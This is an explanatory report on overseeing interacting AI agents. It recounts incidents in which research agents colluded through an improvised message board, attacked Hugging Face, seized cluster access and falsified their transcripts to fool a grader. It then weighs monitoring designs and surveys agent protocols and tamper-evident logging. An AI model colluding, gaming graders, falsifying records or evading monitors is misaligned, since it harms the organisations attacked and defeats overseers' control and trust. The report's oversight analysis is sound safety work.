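The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and from 1.2 million entries on the main board, most of them fragments of files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 in API credits this used. The AI readers made mistakes, and they ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

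The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on which records they received. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and later added about 200, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for a broader set, but OpenAI at first preferred to keep using the existing one because gathering more would take a lot of time. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the board.

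To check whether this final set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another 6. This suggests that the set covered nearly all the agents involved, though with a sample this small the true share could be as low as about 95%. Some activity was missing even from the transcripts they had, partly because sandboxes had reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

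On the final visit, the investigators also found that some records were false. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, hoping to fool the grader. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such changes. All the changes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception, on the smaller set, had missed the practice.

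#### Limits on the investigators

The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems either, so they had to request each dataset. They could talk to staff, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

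The agreed scope was a more serious limit because it excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI is therefore the only public source on what staff saw and why they let the tests continue.

The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR accepted the credits but no payment.

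### Mythos 5 leaves notes on GitHub

A smaller incident the same month shows that the behaviour is not confined to OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described it in its *Incident Report* in August. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks to see whether they could break in. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

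One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs passed on information through a service meant for software.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the disabled safety filters. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

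### Did training agents to take orders contribute?

OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training led to the improvised channels, because the models had learned that working with other agents is helpful. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication changed little, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

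Will Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he writes that training agents to work under an orchestrator may have encouraged them to defer to other agents in general. If so, training for hub-and-spoke systems could make agents less safe when they interact without a hub.

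Some of the agents' reasoning fits this view. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective".

However, deference can't explain everything. Among the 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, the language model identified only 25 that cited an assignment or a division of labour, but 97 that were interested in the grader. Agents were also most likely to find the board if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Will Anderson points out that this may have made them easier to influence, since the other agents gave them an excuse for what they were already doing.

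He calls his claims about the group's influence somewhat speculative, partly because it is unclear how much safety training the models had received. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents similarly, but has no confirmation. A direct test would compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on subagent work, and neither he nor OpenAI reports one. He would be less worried if subagent training is the main cause than if agents had learned to collude as a general strategy for getting results.

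OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Will Anderson warns that making agents resist manipulation could also make them more committed to their current goals, and so harder for people to correct.

### Would a dispatcher, a watched relay or a gateway have helped?

#### A dispatcher

A dispatcher would not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages through the package server. An overseer reading the dispatcher's log would have seen the agents' official reports but not the message board. But a dispatcher might have given the agents less reason to build a board if they could have used it to return an impossible task. OpenAI plans a similar remedy and is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help.

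A dispatcher's list of running agents might also have sped up the shutdown. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the security alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents gained administrator access to the research cluster. OpenAI has since worked on central controls for halting tests, and these controls don't require a dispatcher.

#### A watched relay

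The agents already had a relay, OpenAI's own server, which carried nearly all their messages. Most were in abbreviated English and began with the same two letters. The agents sent about 63,000 messages over five days, not counting files, or roughly nine a minute. No person could have read them all, but reading a few would have revealed the board, and an automated rule could have flagged a package server where agents were creating thousands of folders.

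Watching the server would therefore have given staff the earliest and clearest warning, but it would not have guaranteed a response, as the events of June 27 showed. The agents might also have moved elsewhere if they had noticed a monitor, since they often reasoned about avoiding automated checks and already passed some information through other sites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, but that share might have fallen if staff had been watching the board.

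Giving each agent a private storage area would have been a simpler change. It would have removed that relay instead of monitoring it.

#### A gateway

The server's makers built it to distribute software, but in these tests it was also supposed to be the agents' only route to the internet, so it acted as a gateway. It failed the 1972 standard for a checkpoint because the agents could tamper with it. It was also a large program with many functions, several of which had flaws that the agents were the first to find.

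A small gateway that delivered only approved packages and that the agents could not alter would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even if the message board had stayed up. It would not have stopped the agents from sharing ways to cheat or falsifying their records. OpenAI is now putting two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests, so that if agents break through one, the other still contains them.

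AISI's case is harder for a gateway to handle because its agents had permission to download tools from the internet. GitHub hosts such tools but also lets users post messages, so allowing the whole site would permit posting, and blocking it would prevent downloads. The gateway would have to let agents download files from GitHub while blocking them from posting or creating accounts there.

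## What do communication standards record when agents deal directly?

OpenAI's agents improvised their message board, but companies that want their agents to deal with each other directly can use published communication standards. A standard sets out which messages agents exchange and in what format, so it also shapes what a record of their dealings can contain. The standards' designers have mostly left it to whoever runs each agent to decide whether to keep that record.

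### Bidding for work in the Contract Net

The Contract Net is an early design in which machines divide work by bidding for it. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) simulated it on a network of sensors and processors that together map road traffic. The machine with a task to hand out is the manager for that task, and the machine that takes it is the contractor. Any machine can play either role, or both at once for different tasks.

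In the laptop order, the purchasing agent would be the manager, and the exchange would have four steps:

1. The purchasing agent announces the task to the suppliers' agents. The announcement has a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet (40 laptops in stock), the details a bid must contain (price and delivery date), and a deadline.
2. Each interested agent compares the announcement with others it has received and sends a bid.
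3. The purchasing agent ranks the bids as they arrive and awards the contract, before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
4. The winner reports interim or final results. The purchasing agent can also send a termination message, which ends the contract and any subcontracts under it.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of new contracts. The supplier's agent could hire the carrier this way. Each contract's announcement, bid and award carry the same contract number, so an investigator could match the manager's copies with the contractor's. But each manager monitors only its own contractors, so tracing the whole order would require records from every manager in the chain.

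An earlier bidding system had notarised contracts centrally, but Smith dropped this step to reduce message traffic and keep the negotiation distributed. That made sense because the machines were working on one shared problem and had little reason to dispute a contract afterwards. Smith also let a manager and contractor use a private, shorter encoding for messages that no other machine needed to understand. Someone who recorded all the traffic might therefore be unable to read part of it.

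### Directories and platforms in KQML and FIPA

In the early 1990s, US researchers developed KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a general language for messages between agents. Each message begins with a word that gives its purpose, such as "ask" to request an answer, "tell" to state something, or "advertise" to announce what an agent can do. Agents find each other through facilitators, which are agents that keep a directory and help route messages.

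How much a facilitator's operator can observe depends on the help an agent requests. If the purchasing agent asks the facilitator to recommend a laptop seller, the facilitator returns a name and has no part in what follows. If the agent asks it to recruit a seller, the facilitator passes on the question, but the seller replies directly to the agent. If the agent asks it to broker the exchange, both the question and the answer go through the facilitator.

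The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, described both a message language for agents and the platform on which they run. The language has 22 message types, including the steps of FIPA's version of the Contract Net: a call for proposals, a proposal, an acceptance and a rejection. Every agent registers with the platform's management system, which keeps a list of agents and can force one to stop. An optional directory lists the services agents offer, and a transport service carries messages between platforms.

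The operator of a FIPA platform has the list of running agents that a dispatcher would otherwise keep, and can see who messages whom through the platform's transport service. But FIPA's standards allow agents to bypass this service with direct connections, and they don't require the operator to archive the messages the service carries.

FIPA defined several message types by the sender's state of mind. An agent that sends an "inform" message, for example, is supposed to believe its content, but an overseer could not check whether it does, even with a full archive of the messages.

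### How A2A works

The main current standard for direct dealings between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates version 1.0 to March 12, 2026. By April, more than 150 organisations supported A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), but that figure does not show how many run agents on it. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for agent technology.

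An agent that offers services publishes an agent card, a file with its name, skills, address and login requirements. Other agents can fetch the card from a fixed location on its company's website, find it in a catalogue, or have its address set in advance. No central register is required, so there may be no one who knows which agents exist.

The agent that requests work is the client, and the agent it contacts is the server. The client sends a message, and the server either answers at once or opens a task with its own ID. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working", "input required" and "authorisation required", and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The server should return results as artifacts, such as a file with the order confirmation, and use messages for the related conversation.

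Opaque execution, a guiding principle of the A2A specification, lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools. A client learns what the other agent offers and how far the task has progressed, but not which model the agent runs on, what its memory contains or which other systems it uses.

### The laptop order under A2A

When the order is placed without a dispatcher, the purchasing agent reads the sales agent's card, logs in and asks for 40 laptops. The sales agent opens a task, quotes $1,250 each and marks the task "input required". After a counter-offer, they agree on $1,190 each, and the task ends with an order confirmation. During the bargaining, the sales agent works out its lowest price and gets a manager's approval for the discount. It also opens a separate task with the carrier's agent to arrange collection.

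| Event | Can the buyer log it? | Can the supplier log it? | Can the carrier log it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget agent sets the $48,000 ceiling | Yes | No | No |
| The two sides exchange offers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sales agent works out its lowest price | No | Yes | No |
| The supplier's manager approves the discount | No | Yes | No |
| The sales agent books a collection | No | Yes | Yes |
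| The carrier's agent arranges delivery with the stock agent | Yes | No | Yes |

No company can log all six events. The table shows only what each company could record, and some information may end up in no log.

Suppose the buyer's connection drops just as the sales agent sends an update that only laptops with a US keyboard are left. Under A2A, the buyer may miss that update even after reconnecting, and the supplier's server decides whether to keep it in the task's history, so it's possible that neither side has a record of it. A server can also leave out messages from before the task began, or answer a simple request without opening a task.

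The specification therefore warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the supplier returns its results as artifacts, as the specification advises, the buyer can retrieve the $47,600 total again later. The messages in which the agents negotiated that price are less certain to be retrievable.

There may also be no record linking the two tasks, because the supplier's server creates the ID for the buyer's task and the carrier's server creates a different one for the collection. If the laptops go to the wrong address, the buyer's log won't show what the sales agent told the carrier.

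Even complete logs from both companies may not settle a dispute. An A2A message must have an ID, content and a label showing whether it came from the client or the server. It has no standard field for the time, a signature or the person who authorised it, although companies can add these through an extension. Encryption protects messages in transit but gives neither company proof that a third party could check. If the buyer's log shows a price of $1,190 and the supplier's shows $1,250, no one can tell from the messages alone who changed the figure.

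A2A has one feature that helps an overseer without a dispatcher. A server can send updates on a task to several clients at once, and each must receive the same events in the same sequence. The buyer could therefore run a monitoring program that receives the same updates on a purchase as the purchasing agent. This requires a supplier whose server offers live updates, and the monitor would cover only the buyer's tasks on that server.

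### What A2A requires, recommends and leaves open

The specification distinguishes what developers must do, should do and may do. For overseers, the main rules are these:

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Publish a card, encrypt connections in live use, and authenticate each request by the methods the agent has declared | Check the server's security certificate and the signature on its card | Sign the card |
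| Logging | Keep passwords and personal data out of logs unless they are necessary and protected | Log security events and provide audit trails for sensitive operations | Keep all important messages in the task's history |
| Tracing | Nothing | Pass a shared trace identifier with each request | Carry further trace data through an extension |
| Approval | Explain any approval that the client has to arrange, unless the parties have already agreed the details | Have the client follow the task while it waits | Get the approval from a person directly |

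The specification's only firm rule on logging limits what a log may contain. It doesn't set a log format or a minimum time for keeping records, and it doesn't require either party to show its records to the other. It also expects servers to delete some finished tasks. A supplier could follow every requirement and still have no record of a laptop order a day after completing it.

The identity rules are uneven too. Clients should verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but a card doesn't need to have one. A valid signature shows only that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that no one has changed it since, so the agent may still lack the listed skills or behave badly. The card's list of login methods is also optional, and the specification doesn't make clear what the duty to authenticate means for an agent that declares none.

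Approvals can bypass the client's log. An agent that needs permission can ask the client to arrange it, but it can also contact a person directly and continue as soon as the answer arrives, without telling the client. If the approval comes with a password or access token, sending it back through a chain of agents exposes it to each of them, so the specification recommends a separate, secure route. An overseer may therefore have to look for the approval in another system.

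The recommendation on tracing comes from A2A's guide for companies. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* points out that without a shared identifier, developers have to match the logs of separate services by hand. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* advises clients and servers to log the identifier along with the task and session IDs.

Extensions add more detail, but they may assume a shared logging system. In the extension published by Aion, a software vendor, the client sends trace data to the server, which can pass it on to other agents but should not send any back. Developers are expected to compare the two sides' records in a logging system that both use. This suits agents within one company. In the laptop order, the buyer and the supplier would have matching identifiers, but each would still have to ask the other for its logs.

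### Tools, open networks and payments

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic and now hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, connects agents to tools and data, which A2A doesn't cover. The purchasing agent could use it to query the buyer's inventory. The program that runs the agent, called the host, handles each tool request, so the buyer can log or refuse requests there. This makes the host a natural place for a gateway, whereas A2A leaves each company to build its own.

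MCP doesn't make the host use that position well. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that companies still depend heavily on their own isolation, auditing and approval procedures. The host also cannot see what a tool does after receiving a request.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project for agents that meet on the open internet, links each agent's identity to a cryptographic key that others can look up. Two agents can therefore verify each other's identity without sharing a login provider, and each has better evidence of whom it dealt with. ANP also provides end-to-end encryption, so a relay between the agents can record that they exchanged messages but not the contents.

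The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces the strongest evidence, though only about purchases. Google published it with more than 60 payment and technology companies in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a buyer has authorised. An intent mandate sets limits in advance for a purchase the agent will make alone, while a cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price.

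For the laptop order, the manager could sign an intent mandate for 40 laptops at no more than $48,000 in total. The supplier would then sign a cart listing 40 laptops for $47,600. If either company later changed the price in its copy, the signature would no longer match that copy, so the companies could use these documents to settle the dispute they could not settle with two A2A logs.

Mandates record that an agent had authority and what it bought, but not why it chose this supplier, what it learned while bargaining, or whether other suppliers had agreed to keep their prices high. If the three suppliers' agents in the earlier example colluded on a price of $1,190, the buyer would still hold a valid mandate for every laptop.

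### Gaps in the standards

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for such gaps systematically by checking five protocols, including MCP and A2A, against 11 security principles. They turned each written specification into a formal model and used a program to search for situations in which a principle failed. They found 33 violations in the specifications and ran 42 tests on official software to see which also occurred in practice.

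One principle concerns delegation, the handing of authority from one agent to another. If agent A gives some of its powers to agent B, Zheng and Zhang require that

delegated powers(A, B) ⊆ original powers(A)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. If the purchasing agent may spend $48,000 on laptops, it can authorise another agent to spend $10,000 on laptops, but not $60,000 on laptops or any amount on furniture. A2A has no rule enforcing this limit when one agent passes work to another.

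Another principle is that every operation should leave an audit record, which the researchers express as

number of audit records ≥ number of messages

None of the protocols examined requires comprehensive audit trails. The formula is a weak test because a server could pass it by recording one message twice and omitting another.

Some of the 33 problems are broken rules. For instance, the MCP specification requires servers to clean up tool outputs before returning them, to guard against hidden instructions, but the official developer kit did not do this when Zheng and Zhang examined it. Others are principles that a protocol never adopted, such as the delegation limit that A2A lacks. The researchers label these cases separately, so the total is better read as a list of open design questions than as a count of security holes.

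They also list auditing as unspecified in A2A, although version 1.0 recommends audit trails. They expand ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describe it as a negotiation tool, so their findings about ANP may not apply to the Agent Network Protocol as its developers understand it.

The most important result for overseers is that Zheng and Zhang found 20 further violations when they modelled five ways of connecting protocols through shared software. If one program links MCP and A2A, a malicious instruction in a tool's output can lead an agent to delegate more than it should to another agent. Reading either specification alone would not reveal this problem. An investigator who read only one log would face a similar difficulty, because the cause would be in the log of tool calls and the effect in the log of messages between agents.

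### Trade secrets and the auditor's needs

Designers have good reasons to let agents keep their workings private. A company can offer an agent's skills to partners without revealing the agent's tools, model settings or use of data (MCP Blog, 2026). Hiding these workings also protects personal information in an agent's memory and lets a supplier replace the model behind its agent without asking customers to change anything.

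Auditors lose information for the same reason. They can see that a task is marked "failed", but not whether the sales agent misread the request, its price database was out of date or the carrier refused the job. Xiong and colleagues accept the case for letting companies build their agents as they like, but warn that opacity makes it harder to find faults, check an agent's work and decide who is liable. They conclude that live systems will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

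Opacity also rules out tests for collusion that need an agent's private prompts or access to its model. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A exchanges as observable, but that applies only to what the two agents send each other, not to how either decided what to send.

Much of the missing record, however, has little to do with trade secrets. The buyer and the supplier both know what they offered each other. If each message carried a time and a signature, and both companies had to keep a copy, they could prove what the agents had offered and promised. Neither company would learn anything new about the other's agent, whose reasoning could stay private. The logs could still leak and may contain personal data, which is why the specification recommends keeping such data to a minimum.

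The conflict does exist for information that only one side holds, such as the sales agent's instructions, its lowest price and its dealings with the carrier. The buyer might need this information to find out why an order went wrong, but could also use it to bargain harder next time. A supplier would have more reason to show it to an independent auditor than to the buyer.

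## Can one reliable record be rebuilt from many logs?

After a disputed laptop order, the buyer, the supplier and the carrier might each give an investigator their logs. To turn these into one account, the investigator has to put the entries in order, find the ones that belong to the same job, and check that nobody has changed them. Computer scientists have worked on these problems since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary programs, and many of their methods also suit agents.

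### Why timestamps don't settle the order

The same events can produce different results if they are applied in a different order. A Princeton University lecture gives the example of a bank that keeps two copies of a $1,000 account. One copy adds a $100 deposit and then 1% interest, and ends at $1,111. The other adds the interest first and ends at $1,110.

Sorting entries from many logs by time can put them in the wrong order because each machine has its own clock. A server's clock drifts by about two seconds a month, according to *Lamport Clocks*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides. Programs can exchange many messages in two seconds, so a reply could appear before its question in the merged log. Regular corrections over the network shrink the error but don't remove it.

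Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, if any of these is true:

- a and b occur in the same process, and a comes first
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt
- some event c lies between them, so that a → c and c → b

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, events a and b are concurrent. They may have occurred hours apart, but neither could have affected the other through the recorded messages.

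Even a central dispatcher can log events in the wrong order. Suppose the budget agent sends the dispatcher a lower spending ceiling, then messages the purchasing agent directly, which prompts that agent to send the dispatcher a purchase request. If the budget agent's first message is delayed, the dispatcher logs the request before the lower ceiling. This can't happen if agents communicate only through the dispatcher and each agent's messages are delivered in the order they were sent.

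Lamport proposed giving each process a counter. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message it sends. The recipient moves its counter past that value, so a cause always has a lower number than its effect. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, everyone can sort all events into the same sequence. Part of that sequence is arbitrary, because an event with a lower number did not necessarily come first.

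### A vector clock for the laptop order

Vector clocks, which the computer scientist Friedemann Mattern described in 1989, distinguish events that have a real order from events whose order is arbitrary. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent. It raises its own counter at each event and attaches the list to its messages. The recipient compares that list with its own, keeps the higher value for each agent, and then raises its own counter.

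In this version of the laptop order, the purchasing agent asks for the ceiling, gets a quote and places the order. Meanwhile, the finance department has the budget agent lower the ceiling.

| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector (purchasing, budget, sales) |
|---|---|---|
| A. The purchasing agent asks for the ceiling | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B. The budget agent receives the question | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| C. The budget agent replies "$48,000" | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
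| D. The purchasing agent receives the reply | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| E. The purchasing agent requests a quote | 5 | (3, 2, 0) |
| F. The sales agent receives the request | 6 | (3, 2, 1) |
| G. The sales agent quotes $47,600 | 7 | (3, 2, 2) |
| H. The purchasing agent receives the quote | 8 | (4, 2, 2) |
| I. The purchasing agent places the order | 9 | (5, 2, 2) |
| J. The budget agent lowers the ceiling to $45,000 | 4 | (1, 3, 0) |

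One event happened before another if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower. C (1, 2, 0) came before I (5, 2, 2), because its first and third numbers are lower and its second is equal. But J has a lower purchasing number than I and a higher budget number, so the two are concurrent, and these records don't show whether the agent placed the order before or after the cut. Ordering the events by their Lamport counters, 4 and 9, would put the cut first without evidence.

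The vector does show what the purchasing agent could have known. Its entry for the budget agent was still 2 when the purchasing agent placed the order, so no message reflecting the budget agent's third event, the cut, had reached the purchasing agent. This is more useful than the exact time for deciding who was at fault.

With language models, the software should update the vector when a message enters the model's context, not when it reaches the mailbox. An agent may act before reading a message that has arrived, as in Paliskara and colleagues' group bookings. Vector clocks also become bulky, since a system of 1,000 agents needs 1,000 numbers on each message, and they rely on every agent counting honestly.

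### Causes that leave no record

Lamport described a gap that affects all such schemes. A person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower number because the phone call happens outside the system.

The caller could pass on the first request's number, so that the friend's computer uses a higher one. Otherwise, the two computers need real clocks that agree closely enough. Lamport's condition is

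ε ≤ μ(1 − κ)

Here ε is the largest difference between two clocks, μ is the shortest time in which an event on one machine can influence another machine, and κ is the error in how fast a clock runs, about one in a million for a quartz clock. If influence takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel between two companies, even through a hidden channel, clocks that agree to within 49 milliseconds will never put an effect before its cause. But the clocks only show which event came first, not whether it caused the other, and both companies have to set their clocks honestly.

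The message board that OpenAI's agents built was a channel of this kind. Vector clocks on the official messages would have marked the agents' actions as concurrent, so an investigator should read "concurrent" as "no recorded influence".

### Taking a snapshot of a running system

Sometimes an investigator needs the state of the whole system, such as the total amount of money the agents have reserved. Checking the agents one at a time can give a wrong answer. Suppose the budget agent transfers an authorisation to spend $47,600 to the purchasing agent. If the investigator checks the budget agent before the transfer and the purchasing agent after it, the money is counted twice. If the investigator checks the budget agent after it sends the authorisation, and the purchasing agent before the authorisation arrives, the money isn't counted at all.

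*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) solved this with a special message called a marker. One agent starts by recording its state, then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. When another agent receives its first marker, it immediately records its state, records the channel the marker came on as empty, and sends markers in the same way. On every other incoming channel, it records as in transit the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker.

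The $47,600 appears exactly once in the combined record, as held by the sender, held by the recipient or in transit. The agents can keep working throughout, but the method requires channels that deliver every message in order.

The resulting snapshot may not match the system at any single moment, although the system could have passed through the state it shows. Snapshots work well for detecting conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "every agent has finished", but they could miss a brief overspend that falls between two of them. The markers also travel only along channels that the designers know about, so a snapshot would miss messages on an improvised board.

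### Following one job from agent to agent

Distributed tracing links the log entries that belong to the same job. When the manager asks for 40 laptops, the software creates a random trace identifier for the whole job, and each agent's step gets its own identifier. Every message carries the trace identifier and the sender's step identifier, and the recipient logs both. A program can then collect all entries with the same trace identifier and join them into a tree. The Trace Context web standard sets a common format for passing these two identifiers between companies' software.

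| Step | Agent | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing agent | The manager |
| 2 | Budget agent | Step 1 |
| 3 | Supplier's sales agent | Step 1 |
| 4 | Carrier's agent | Step 3 |
| 5 | Stock agent | Step 4 |

A2A recommends, but doesn't require, that agents pass on the trace identifier. If the sales agent doesn't pass it to the carrier's agent, the carrier's software starts a new trace, and the stock agent joins that one. Although the buyer owns both the purchasing agent and the stock agent, nothing in its logs then connects the order with the delivery.

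The program that runs the agent should therefore attach the identifier automatically, rather than rely on the model to do it. Even then, a dishonest agent can drop the identifier or copy it onto unrelated work, so investigators can't treat it as proof. Many tracing systems also keep records of only a sample of jobs. A sample is enough to find slow software, which is what engineers built tracing for, but an investigator needs the record of the particular job that went wrong.

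### Making changes to a log detectable

If the supplier changes a price in its log after a dispute begins, correct ordering and tracing won't help. A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

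In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ entryₖ)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined. Altering entry 10 changes its hash and every later one. But the supplier could recalculate the rest of the chain, so the method only works if someone else holds a later hash. If the buyer has kept the supplier's signed hash for entry 50, the supplier cannot change any of the first 50 entries without producing a hash that differs from the one it signed.

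Proving that an old entry is in the chain takes a lot of data, because the checker has to recalculate every later step. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the proof. The log's keeper hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the keeper supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, and the checker uses them to recalculate the root. A log with a million entries needs

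log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

or 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. In a hash chain, a proof for an entry in the middle would need about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes. Doubling the size of the tree adds only one hash to the proof.

#### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses Merkle trees to protect most of the web. Browsers trust many companies to issue certificates, which confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. In 2011, intruders broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers then designed the system, and its specification came out in 2013.

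An issuing company submits each new certificate to the logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. Major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A log can also use another short list of hashes to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

An operator could still show different trees to different people. Each tree would look valid by itself, so people would notice the difference only by comparing roots.

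Companies could adapt this system for agents. Browsers make logging compulsory by rejecting certificates that lack proof of it, and an ordering system could similarly refuse any purchase without proof of logging. Negotiations, unlike certificates, are usually private, so the companies could log only hashes of their messages and reveal the originals if a dispute arose. They would have to add a random value to each message before hashing it, or an outsider could work out a price by hashing every plausible figure and comparing the results with the log.

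### PeerReview: computers that audit each other

An unaltered log can still describe bad behaviour. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system that also checks whether each computer followed the rules, even when the computers belong to organisations that don't trust each other. It works in four steps:

1. Signed logs. The sender adds a message to its own hash chain and sends it with a signed hash. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own, so each side can prove that the other recorded the exchange.
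2. Witnesses. Each computer has several others as witnesses, and anyone who receives its signed hashes forwards them to those witnesses. The witnesses then request its log and check that every hash fits a single chain.
3. Replay. A witness starts a correct copy of the computer's software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ, the signed log is evidence that anyone can check.
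4. Challenges. If a computer doesn't answer a request for its log or acknowledge a message, the others treat it as suspect and can refuse to deal with it until it responds.

The second step catches a computer that keeps two conflicting records. In one of the paper's examples, a server with ten units of storage grants eight to one client and five to another. Each client sees a proper reply, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two replies.

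#### What it guarantees

If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, directly or through a chain of messages, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty computers involved. No correct computer is ever exposed, and none stays under suspicion forever. For this to hold, each computer or at least one of its witnesses must be correct.

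A guarantee of eventual detection sets no deadline, and faults are detected only after they have had an effect. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough when the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. Witnesses also cannot check facts from outside the system. A faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and a sales agent could claim to have 40 laptops in stock when it has 30.

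#### What it costs

The average time for an empty request to a file server rose from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, mostly because of signatures. This delay hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to reply. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server had to repeat the work of two others. In an email system with five witnesses per computer, average network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. Operators can postpone much of the checking until quiet periods, but then they discover faults later.

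The number of witnesses depends on how much certainty the operators want. Suppose that up to 10% of 1,000 computers may be faulty. To be sure of catching every detectable fault, each computer needs 100 witnesses. If the operators accept a small probability P that some computer has only faulty witnesses, the number needed is

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

rounded up, where N is the number of computers and φ is the faulty share. With P at 1%, five witnesses are enough.

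That saving assumes faults occur independently. Since agents on the same model tend to act alike, five witnesses running the same model might be little better than a single witness. Ordinary software, or models from different companies, would make safer witnesses.

### Why replay is harder with language models

PeerReview requires deterministic software, which always gives the same output from the same starting state and inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. For ordinary programs, PeerReview handles randomness by saving the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

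A saved seed may not be enough to replay a language model's output exactly. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded. If that changes a single word, the rest of the answer can diverge. The provider may also have withdrawn the model, or the agent's supplier may refuse to share its prompts. Even when exact replay is possible, five witnesses would need five more runs of the model.

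A less demanding option is to log the model's answers as outside inputs and replay only the ordinary code around the model. Witnesses could then confirm that the program asked a director to approve a $47,600 order and that it sent the order exactly as the model wrote it, but they could not tell whether ordering was a good idea. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest checking the log directly against written rules, such as a spending limit, instead of replaying it.

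Exact replay would also miss some failures. If hidden instructions in a quote misled the purchasing agent, a perfect copy given the same quote would be misled in the same way. The outputs would match, so the audit would find no fault.

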